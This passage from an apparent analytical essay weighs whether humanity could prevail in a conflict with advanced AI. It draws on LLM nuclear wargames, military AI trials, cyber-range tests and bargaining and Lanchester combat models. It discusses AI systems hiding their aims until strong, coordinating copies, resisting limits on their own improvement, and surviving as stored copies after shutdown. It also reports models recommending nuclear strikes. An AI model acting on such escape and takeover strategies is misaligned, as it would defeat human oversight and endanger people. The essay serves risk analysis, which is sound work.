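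Nine games had no explicit deadline, and twelve had one. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 kept showing restraint while its opponents took territory in games without a deadline, but it escalated sharply as defeat approached in games that had one. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini correctly identified this pattern but wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold again. GPT-5.2 then ordered a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game with a deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, yet it still predicted only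 a threat. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built up its reputation on purpose.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice through accidents and once because Gemini chose it. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

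The scoring rule explains some of this. Each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made concessions therefore lost ground automatically, even if those concessions might have been sensible in a real crisis. The models could see the results of earlier turns and may have learned this. No people played, so the study can't show whether human leaders would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules. The scenarios also differed in their stories as well as their deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the two effects.

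*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the opponent's choices. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a fixed game. Alpha has nuclear weapons, and its rival Beta has none and can't retaliate. A launch destroys Beta and wins the game immediately. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

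| Alpha's position | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

When Alpha was winning easily, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate for the English prompt from 40 to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave a rate of 37 per cent. Neither instruction concerned strategy or the value of human life. The model's Japanese reasoning often included moral costs and the deaths of millions, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is responsible, but could not check this without access to the training data.

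Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of the language. One of them, GPT-5.2, did so in at least 93 per cent of runs, but in Payne's games without a deadline it used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of cases. The difference is consistent with the effect of deadlines that Payne found, since Touchent's models faced a final round, although the two games differ in many other ways. Neither study alone is enough to call GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive.

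Launching is always the winning move in Touchent's game. By that standard, a model that does not launch when it is already winning has played worse, but most people would probably think it had shown better judgement.

### Plans made by officers and by software

The US Air Force has compared people and software at a more limited task, battle planning. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. According to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the second experiment tested software that had been developed in two weeks. It made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams of people, and was about as accurate as they were.

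Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The solutions are useful only if someone can pick out the good ones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software made attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of the plans would work. A general said people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. At one minute per plan, a person would need 100 hours to check 6,000.

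The third experiment produced a clearer difference in quality. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results for detailed plans involving several kinds of forces.

| Planner | Time needed | Plans graded viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best software | Under 1 minute | 97% |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The comparison favours the software in two ways. It sets the best of several programs against typical human performance. It also uses a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The scenario is therefore a fair test of how people cope with an unfamiliar problem, which is supposed to be a human strength, but a poor guide to how experienced planners do at their usual work.

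The plans had to account for fuel, timing, routes, risk and the mix of forces. A computer is well suited to checking many such constraints at once, while a person in a hurry may overlook one. But a valid plan can still fail if the enemy anticipates it, and a grade for validity doesn't measure that. Testing whether the software's plans were also harder to beat would require an opponent who saw the first moves and reacted.

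### The AlphaDogfight trials

In one military contest, a program did clearly beat a person. On 20 August 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger". The American defence research agency DARPA organised the competition, and Heron's program reached the final by beating other companies' programs (DARPA, 2020). If each fight had been a coin toss, the program would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five.

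The program won mainly by flying aggressively and shooting accurately. Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes how the program turned hard from the start to take difficult shots from wide angles, and quotes the commentators on its "superhuman aiming ability". It had trained on at least four billion examples. The pilot's more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 had not prepared him for an opponent that could reliably hit from such positions. In the last fight he changed tactics and dived to 13,000 feet to drag the program towards the ground. This seemed to work for a few seconds, until the program got behind him again (The Next Web, 2020).

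The conditions were artificial. Fortune (2020) reports that the pilot wore a virtual reality headset and that each aircraft had only a simulated gun, which worked much like a laser beam. The program also had perfect information about the fight, whereas a real pilot has to find the enemy first and may lose sight of it. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, warned that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". The Next Web also raised the possibility that the program had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator, in which case part of its advantage would disappear in a real aircraft.

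## Whether people could win a conflict with advanced AI

Nobody has fought a war against an AI system that pursued its own goals, so the evidence on who would win consists mostly of arguments and analogies with games. The arguments are premised on an AI that tries to control something people also want. Whether anyone will build such a system is a separate question. Winning here means that people keep enough control to decide their own future, even if the conflict does great damage.

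### The argument from superior intelligence

AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, argues that intelligence is a kind of power. It defines intelligence broadly, as any trait that helps someone make effective decisions. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people would defeat an equal number of chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees joined forces. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would defeat humanity. Nobody can say exactly how it would win, just as an amateur playing Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can safely predict that he will win.

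The argument works only if there are so many possible strategies that a better thinker can find some that others miss. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. AISafety.info considers the real world complex enough for better thinking to matter, and expects a superintelligence to combine advantages in business, persuasion, hacking and technology.

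Poker and Stratego lend this some support, because machines won by calculation at games where people had expected psychology to protect them. But in the website's chess comparison, Carlsen and the amateur start with the same pieces, while an AI and humanity would not start with equal resources. Its chimpanzee comparison does not separate individual intelligence from everything that people have built up over centuries.

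The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people owe their power more to passing on knowledge than to individual brilliance. Modern people have much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors, yet they produce vastly more. On this view, an AI would need access to knowledge, factories and institutions as well as intelligence. People control the factories and institutions for now, but they have already given AI systems much of the knowledge by training them on it.

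### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can then run a great many copies.

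His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assume that the system arrives around 2036. Training takes about 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore provide

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

which is about 317 million years, or several hundred million copies working for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

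These inputs are very uncertain. Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy is ten times higher, which would reduce the number to about 32 million copies for the same training run. That would still be more than ten times the size of the US armed forces, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. But it assumes that the copies would be as useful as people, including at work that takes months.

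Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the AI systems by switching off the servers, though he accepts that this would make things harder for the systems. He expects companies and armies to be using AI throughout their work by the time of a conflict, including to run robots and weapons. The systems could behave well until they had a good chance of winning, as rebels often do, and get human allies to protect some of their computers.

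Karnofsky assumes that the systems share a goal and coordinate, and asks only what would follow. Copies of one model might well coordinate in this way. Systems from different companies might compete instead, which could give people time to react. But a war between powerful AI systems could also be terrible for everyone else.

### The argument from resources

The blogger titotal wrote about playing Stockfish at odds partly to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and saw little point in discussing the details of such a fight. titotal replies that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be much smarter than they are but still depend on them for electricity and servers, and face the world's armed forces. titotal concludes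 that some differences in resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome.

titotal does not claim that the chess figures carry over, since generals have won battles against much larger armies. Real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies, all of which titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side.

Newer engines built to play at a handicap weaken the chess evidence. Leela's odds versions, trained against human mistakes, beat very strong players in fast games while giving up a queen, the same handicap with which titotal won. In the later comments on titotal's post, a player rated around 2100 on Lichess describes losing badly to one of them from a position that should have been an easy win. Titotal's win therefore showed the limits of one program's method rather than of machine intelligence in general. Anyone who tests a single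 AI system to find out how large a lead people need could likewise mistake that system's limits for those of AI in general.

People still beat the odds engines if the handicap is large enough and they have time to think, so the principle holds. The engines also had advantages that an AI at war might lack. They practised against an imitation of human players, and losing had no consequences for them. An AI could study human behaviour in great detail, but it couldn't practise by fighting thousands of wars against humanity.

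One reader of titotal's post objected that a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might never get to use their early advantage. This is a serious gap in the chess analogy, because an engine has to start the game without its queen, while an AI could wait until it had more resources. However, the objection assumes that the AI can hide its aims from the start, and a less capable predecessor might be caught first and alert people to the danger.

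Another reader pointed out that people beat computer opponents in strategy games even at the hardest settings, where the computer often receives extra resources. People are the more intelligent side in these games, so their success suggests that a large advantage in ability can outweigh a moderate disadvantage in resources.

An AI could also win without being better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that some people understand certain positions better than Stockfish does, but that Stockfish would still beat all of them. Finding tasks that an AI does badly therefore helps only if people can make the conflict depend on those tasks. Kramnik managed this against Deep Fritz only until its team learned to avoid queen exchanges.

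### Whether long plans favour the better thinker

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far surpass people at many kinds of work, but doubt that long-term strategy will be one of them. Advanced weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. The future of a company or country also depends on many people whose actions are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman therefore expect extra intelligence to help less as plans get longer, and an AI engineer to be worth more than an AI chief executive.

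Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership, citing the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85 and mayors about 0.6. If processing speed were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, which starts at about 3 standard deviations above the average.

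Long-term strategy is also hard to train. Suppose a system receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is 0.95^H, which is 36 per cent for 20 steps but 0.6 per cent for 100. AlphaZero could try a line of play, return to the same position and try another, but a system acting in the real world cannot return to an earlier situation to try again.

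One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-term plan that works. The test scores are also weak evidence about a superintelligence, because they compare people with each other, and voters and company boards choose leaders for many reasons besides intelligence.

A bigger problem is that a winner may not need to predict very far ahead. If both sides revise their plans every week, the one that predicts each week slightly better can gain a little each time and end up far ahead after a year. Chess engines win this way, without seeing from the opening how the game will end. In the GENSTRAT betting games, stronger language models had their largest advantage where the best move depended on later events, although those games were short.

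The essay gives GPT-3 as an example of recent progress, and AI systems can now do much longer tasks than GPT-3 could. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit research group, that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. But these tasks have clear tests of success, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at that kind of work. Nobody has measured whether an AI can carry out a strategy over several years against people who are trying to stop it.

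### AI systems on the human side

People could also use AI in such a conflict. Barak and Edelman see the relevant contest as one between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools for short-term tasks, such as writing secure software, detecting intrusions and monitoring other systems. For the hostile AI to win, its long-term goals would have to make it much more capable than people with these tools. Checking a solution is also usually easier than finding one, so people might safely use ideas from AI that they couldn't have had themselves. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control could help defeat a more intelligent one.

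Chess supports part of this argument, because even an ordinary player with an engine and plenty of time would probably draw most games against Stockfish, but the person would contribute little. In US Air Force experiments, software produced attack plans far faster than people could check them. In a fast conflict, people might have to choose between acting slowly and letting their AI systems act alone.

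Letting AI helpers act alone is safe only if they stay loyal. Karnofsky objects that a balance of power between companies' or countries' AI systems would not protect people if the systems worked together against people. Barak and Edelman reply that a system with only short-term goals has no reason to join a rebellion. They concede that training on short tasks could produce long-term goals by accident, but expect avoiding this to be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can build helpers they can trust, and results from games can't settle that question.

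Some evidence suggests that AI helps defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had several of them search a copy of its research platform for faults over two weeks. AISI reports that its staff found and fixed several real problems this way.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI also tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over. The table shows results from 2026.

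| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but by May the model had done so three times. The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78 per cent (one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit). Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve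 hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault ended one further run by GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Astra models formed and tested their own ideas about the network and built the tools they needed. AISI had not seen models do this on earlier ranges. The models therefore solved a problem for which the designers had not prepared a solution, which is some evidence that they have the flexible reasoning people have claimed as their own advantage.

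None of these tests had live defenders. In July, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy does have automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for the intruder or responded to it. The tests therefore measure how well a model can overcome fixed defences, not how it would do against a capable adversary who notices the attack and reacts.

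Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, and a set-up error gave them more access at the start than the researchers intended. The network was small and had no real users. But the models worked without human help, and AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

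Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is similarly cautious. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

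AI models have been less successful in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes a British government trial of AI for cyber defence, warns that results from artificial environments provide only limited evidence about real use.

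### Why the sides might fight or settle

Even a side that expects to win may prefer a deal, because war destroys some of what both sides want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard bargaining model from the study of war. Two sides divide resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything that is left after the war has destroyed a share d. If the AI's chance of winning is p, it expects p(1 − d) from war and people expect (1 − p)(1 − d). A deal that gives the AI a share x is at least as good as war for both sides if

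p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources from war. Both sides therefore do better under any deal that gives the AI more than 0.4 but less than 0.6. The width of this range always equals d, the share of resources destroyed, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

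Goldstein argues that three problems could still lead to war. One is disagreement about who would win. If both sides think they have a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Such disagreement is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war to learn from, and people may not take an AI seriously as an opponent. The Jakarta Post reported that even AISI, whose job is to measure these abilities, was surprised by how fast they improved.

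Another problem is that the AI may be getting stronger. Suppose the two sides divide resources worth 1 in each of four years, and a war in the first year would decide who gets them in all four. After the first year, the AI's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If people fight at once, they expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year, or 1.6 in total. If they wait, the AI will later need to offer them only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, they would receive 1 + 3 × 0.08 = 1.24, less than they expect from fighting. An equal split every year would give each side 2, but people couldn't trust the AI to keep to it once it was stronger.

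Finally, a war may be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can often rely on shared boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, so neither side would have an obvious place to stop.

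Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AI systems and giving them legal rights or even territory. He also suggests building systems with varied designs, which might find it harder to coordinate against people. But he recognises that an AI might fight over a limit on its own improvement, because accepting the limit would weaken it in every later negotiation. Property and territory would give AI systems a reason to avoid conflict, but would also reduce people's advantage in resources, which titotal's argument relies on.

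Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems pose little threat and much stronger ones could fight with almost no losses. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 per cent of the resources, people could expect to get only about 1 to 2 per cent of the resources from a deal.

### How the answer depends on the adversary

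Most of the game results concern narrow systems, which are excellent at one task and can do little else. People would almost certainly win a wider conflict against such a system. It might beat every pilot in a simulated dogfight, but it can't stop people from cutting its power or refusing to fight that way. People can also look for flaws and keep exploiting them, as MaNa did in his live game against AlphaStar. A narrow system is more dangerous when people use it as a weapon, because they can choose where to use it and repair its flaws.

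A single general system at human level would be harder to deal with, but a state would have far more people, money and equipment. AISafety.info expects an AI with about as much power as people to make deals, which fits Goldstein's model. Results from general-purpose models are more relevant than those from chess programs. GPT-6 Astra's success at new puzzle games suggests people can no longer count on an unfamiliar situation to defeat a machine. AI also matched coached champion debaters at their own pace, so it might recruit human helpers quite well. However, a system that is only at human level on average may misread a poker hand and still break into a network faster than a team of experts, so people would need to defend most carefully where it is strongest.

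If an advanced AI ran many coordinated copies of itself, people could lose their advantage in numbers. OpenAI Five, a team of copies of one network, beat a world-champion team. But identical copies share weaknesses. One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row with the same approach, and a single flaw could likewise affect millions of copies at once. The copies might learn from their losses and correct the flaw, as Libratus did overnight, so people would have to exploit it quickly and on a large scale. The result would probably depend on who controlled the computers and power stations, and on whether the AI systems working for people stayed loyal.

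Fighting a system far above human ability would be most like playing a chess engine on equal terms, which even the best players would now almost always lose. People would need a large advantage in resources, and we can't tell from games how large. Even odds chess, in which the engine starts with fewer pieces, may be too optimistic a guide, because the engine can't add pieces before the game, while an AI might acquire money, computers and allies before anyone knew there was a conflict. Such a system could still have exploitable flaws, as OpenAI Five did, but only 29 of the 3,193 teams that played OpenAI Five online beat it, and in a real conflict people might get only a few attempts. They would have a reasonable chance if they discovered the system while it still depended on machines they controlled, but probably very little chance once it no longer did.

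## How a catastrophe would change such a conflict

A catastrophe could change how much an advanced AI depends on computers and power stations that people control, possibly within days. Some disasters, such as a huge volcanic eruption, have nothing to do with AI and would damage both sides. Others might kill or scatter most people but leave an AI running the infrastructure that survived. If the damage mainly hit power supplies and factories, the AI might instead lose electricity, new chips and the people who repair its machines.

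Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) of the RAND Corporation use "global catastrophic risk" for incidents that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and "existential risk" for those that could cause human extinction. Both terms describe harm to people, but in a conflict with an AI, harm to the AI matters just as much.

The evidence on such conflicts varies widely in quality. Historians have counted how often the weaker side won past wars, though both sides in those wars were human. Mathematical models of combat give exact results, but only for the simplified battles they assume. Claims about what an AI would do after a disaster are conjecture.

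### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how fast two forces destroy each other. Suppose P people fight M machine units, such as armed robots. Each machine unit puts m people out of action per day, and each person puts p machine units out of action. If everyone can aim at any enemy in range, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

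dP/dt = −mM and dM/dt = −pP

It follows that pP² − mM² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, some people are still fighting when the last machine unit stops, and if it is negative, the machines win. The two sides break even when

m/p = (P/M)²

Under the square law, a force outnumbered two to one must be four times as effective to match its enemy. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that at exactly four times the effectiveness, both forces shrink towards zero together, so winning takes slightly more.

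Lanchester's linear law covers fighting in which people meet one opponent at a time, or fire into an area without aiming. Losses then depend on the numbers on both sides. The quantity pP − mM stays constant, and the sides are evenly matched when m/p = P/M. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the linear law suits ancient hand weapons and modern indirect fire, while the square law suits direct fire. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) adds that a small increase in numbers can make up for poor skill under the square law, but not under the linear law.

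The table starts with ten people per machine unit and shows how many times as effective as a person each unit must be to break even. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 for modern warfare, which mixes both kinds of fighting.

| Losses before the fighting | People per machine unit | Square law | Exponent of 1.5 | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| People lose 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
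| Machines lose 90% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both lose 90% | 10 | 100 | 32 | 10 |

The starting ratio is arbitrary. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million AI copies would mean roughly 26 living people per copy, but most people are not soldiers and a copy running in a data centre is not a fighting unit.

The square law also assumes that all of a side's forces can fight together, which requires communication. Suppose 1,000 people face 100 machine units. If the people are in ten groups of 100 that cannot contact each other, the machines can fight one group at a time. Each group has a strength of 100² = 10,000, so the ten groups total 100,000, compared with 1,000,000 for a single force of 1,000. To match the divided groups, each machine unit needs to be only 10 times as effective as a person, instead of 100 times. Losing contact therefore weakens the people as much as losing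 68 per cent of their number would, although under the linear law it would not weaken them.

Hiding can help a small force. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed model, proposed by Seymour Deitchman for ambushes, in which one side aims its fire and the other can only fire into an area. If H hidden fighters face V visible attackers, the equations are

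dV/dt = −aH and dH/dt = −bVH

and the sides break even when aH = bV²/2. Suppose each hidden fighter stops one attacker every two days (a = 0.5), and each attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of hitting any given hidden fighter (b = 0.001). Ten hidden fighters then break even with 100 attackers. If the number of attackers doubles, the defenders need 40 fighters. The hidden side could be people in a ruined city, or machines that people have not found.

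These models leave out most of what a catastrophe would change. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation* of the combat rule notes that they describe two isolated forces that receive no reinforcements and whose effectiveness stays constant. They therefore exclude hunger, repairs, new factories, learning and surrender. They also assume that each unit stops one enemy at a time, whereas a failed power station could stop thousands of machine units at once. Even in human battles, the ratio of forces alone is a poor guide to who wins. The table is useful for showing which losses matter most, but the figure of 10,000 is not a real-world estimate.

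### A disaster that damages both sides

If people and machines both lose 90 per cent of their numbers, the ratio between them does not change. The outcome would then depend more on which side could keep going and rebuild.

The need for supplies would probably favour people at first. Data centres need constant electricity and cooling as well as spare parts, and advanced chips come from a few factories with suppliers all over the world. People need food, water and medicine, but a village can grow food without a global supply chain. If a tenth of an AI's remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 35 per cent would still work after ten years and 10 per cent after about 22. This failure rate is an assumption, and the real rate would depend on how heavily the chips were used.

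However, an AI, unlike a person, can survive as a copy on a storage device, which needs no power. The copy could start again years later if someone connected the device to a working computer.

The population would also recover slowly. If it fell by 90 per cent and then grew by 2 per cent a year, close to the fastest rate the world has ever sustained, it would need about 116 years to regain its old size. Industry might recover sooner or might not recover at all. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of extinction risks, treats irrecoverable collapse as a possible outcome short of extinction. The whole modern economy has never collapsed before, so any estimate of its recovery time is conjecture.

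The disaster would make much of the AI's knowledge outdated. Its training data would describe working ports, banks and hospitals, many of which would no longer exist. Survivors' knowledge would be outdated too, but they could see what had changed around them, while an AI would need working cameras and networks or people willing to report to it. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games suggests that an AI could adapt to new rules, but in those games it received accurate information after every move. In a damaged world, its information would be patchy and sometimes false.

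After a catastrophe, an AI's broad knowledge of medicine, farming and engineering would still be valuable, and survivors without the internet might want its advice enough to restore its power supply. The AI would need them to make repairs, so both sides would have a reason to make a deal. But people would be helping a possible enemy recover, and they might not be able to tell how fast it was recovering.

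Governments would also have to work out what had happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to diagnose the situation, discuss options and recommend a response. After a real catastrophe, officials might face the same task without reliable communications, and they could blame an AI for a disaster it did not cause.

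### A disaster that leaves machines with the surviving infrastructure

This situation looks worst for people. If 90 per cent of them die and the machines lose nothing, each machine unit needs only to match one person. But the machines would lose nothing only if they could operate without the people who had died.

RAND's May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined this dependence. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. After studying three kinds of global disaster, they concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for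 an AI but not impossible.

The team decided that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to support it

The last of these matters most after a disaster. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". This is an untested expert judgement about current infrastructure, so capable repair robots could make it wrong.

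If every machine unit depends on human workers, and the number of running units falls in proportion to the workforce, a 90 per cent loss of people also removes 90 per cent of the machines. The ratio of people to units stays at ten to one, so under Lanchester's square law each unit must still be 100 times as effective as a person to match them. If only half the units depend on people, 55 per cent of all units keep running after the same loss. There are then about 1.8 people per unit, and each unit must be about 3.3 times as effective as a person.

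Losses in a real catastrophe would be uneven. Even a tenth of the world's population would be about 800 million people, far more than would be needed to maintain data centres. Upkeep would depend on whether people with the right skills survived near the equipment and agreed to do it. An AI that controlled the remaining electricity and food transport could give them good reasons to agree.

An AI in this position would also have better information than the survivors. It would learn about the damaged world through the surviving sensors and networks, and people might have to communicate through systems that it controlled. This could put them in the position of the ten isolated groups in the earlier example. The machines might also recover faster. If automated factories could double the number of machines every year, they would make up a 90 per cent loss in about 3.3 years, while people would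 need more than a century. No factory can yet do this without human workers and suppliers, so this speed is conjecture.

Vermeer's reasons for optimism concern survival more than victory. According to Scientific American, people are so numerous and widely dispersed that even an event that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But if 800,000 people were spread evenly, there would be about one for every 180 square kilometres of land. Dispersal would help some of them survive but make it very hard for them to act together. According to The Sociable, the RAND report also warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

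The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such threats, argues in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that RAND set the wrong test. The group says that conquerors rarely kill everyone and instead show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01 per cent, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The group adds that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals.

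The Rotterdam figure is a poor estimate of how many deaths it would take to gain control. It leaves out everyone who died in the rest of the invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already winning. They could also expect most of the population to survive the occupation, while people who expected an AI to kill them would have little reason to surrender. But the group is right on its main point, that people could lose control of their future while nearly all of them were still alive. RAND's survival figures do not measure that loss.

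### A disaster that cuts machines off

If the machines lose 90 per cent of their units and people lose nobody, the square law requires each remaining unit to be 10,000 times as effective as a person. Losing electricity would have the fastest effect, because a data centre stops working once its backup power runs out. A lack of repairs would probably take weeks or months to matter, and a lack of new chips might take years. An AI that lost only its chip supply would therefore have time to look for another.

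People depend on much of the same infrastructure. Electricity pumps water, keeps food cold and runs hospitals, so a long power failure would kill many people. If half of them died while the machines lost 90 per cent, there would be 50 people per machine unit, and the square law would give 2,500 instead of 10,000. People would also lose the AI systems that were helping them. They would keep their printed books and practical skills, and could still talk to anyone nearby, but would struggle to coordinate over long distances.

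For this reason, deliberately cutting an AI off would be a desperate measure. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines emergency options against an AI that has spread around the world. These options would badly disrupt services that people need, and they might not work.

A catastrophe might fail to defeat an AI because a few surviving copies could be enough for it to recover. An AI that kept a small number of computers with their own power supply could wait while people rebuilt. Its information about the world would become more outdated the longer it was cut off, but each restored power line and network would make its recovery easier. People would have to check old machines before reconnecting them, even though they badly needed working equipment. Checking every computer in the world would be impractical, but how well an AI could hide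 this way is conjecture.

### Wars won by the weaker side

Past wars offer some hope to a side with fewer resources. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), studied about 200 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them, but its share of wins fell from 88.2 per cent in the first half of the 19th century to 48.8 per cent in the second half of the 20th.

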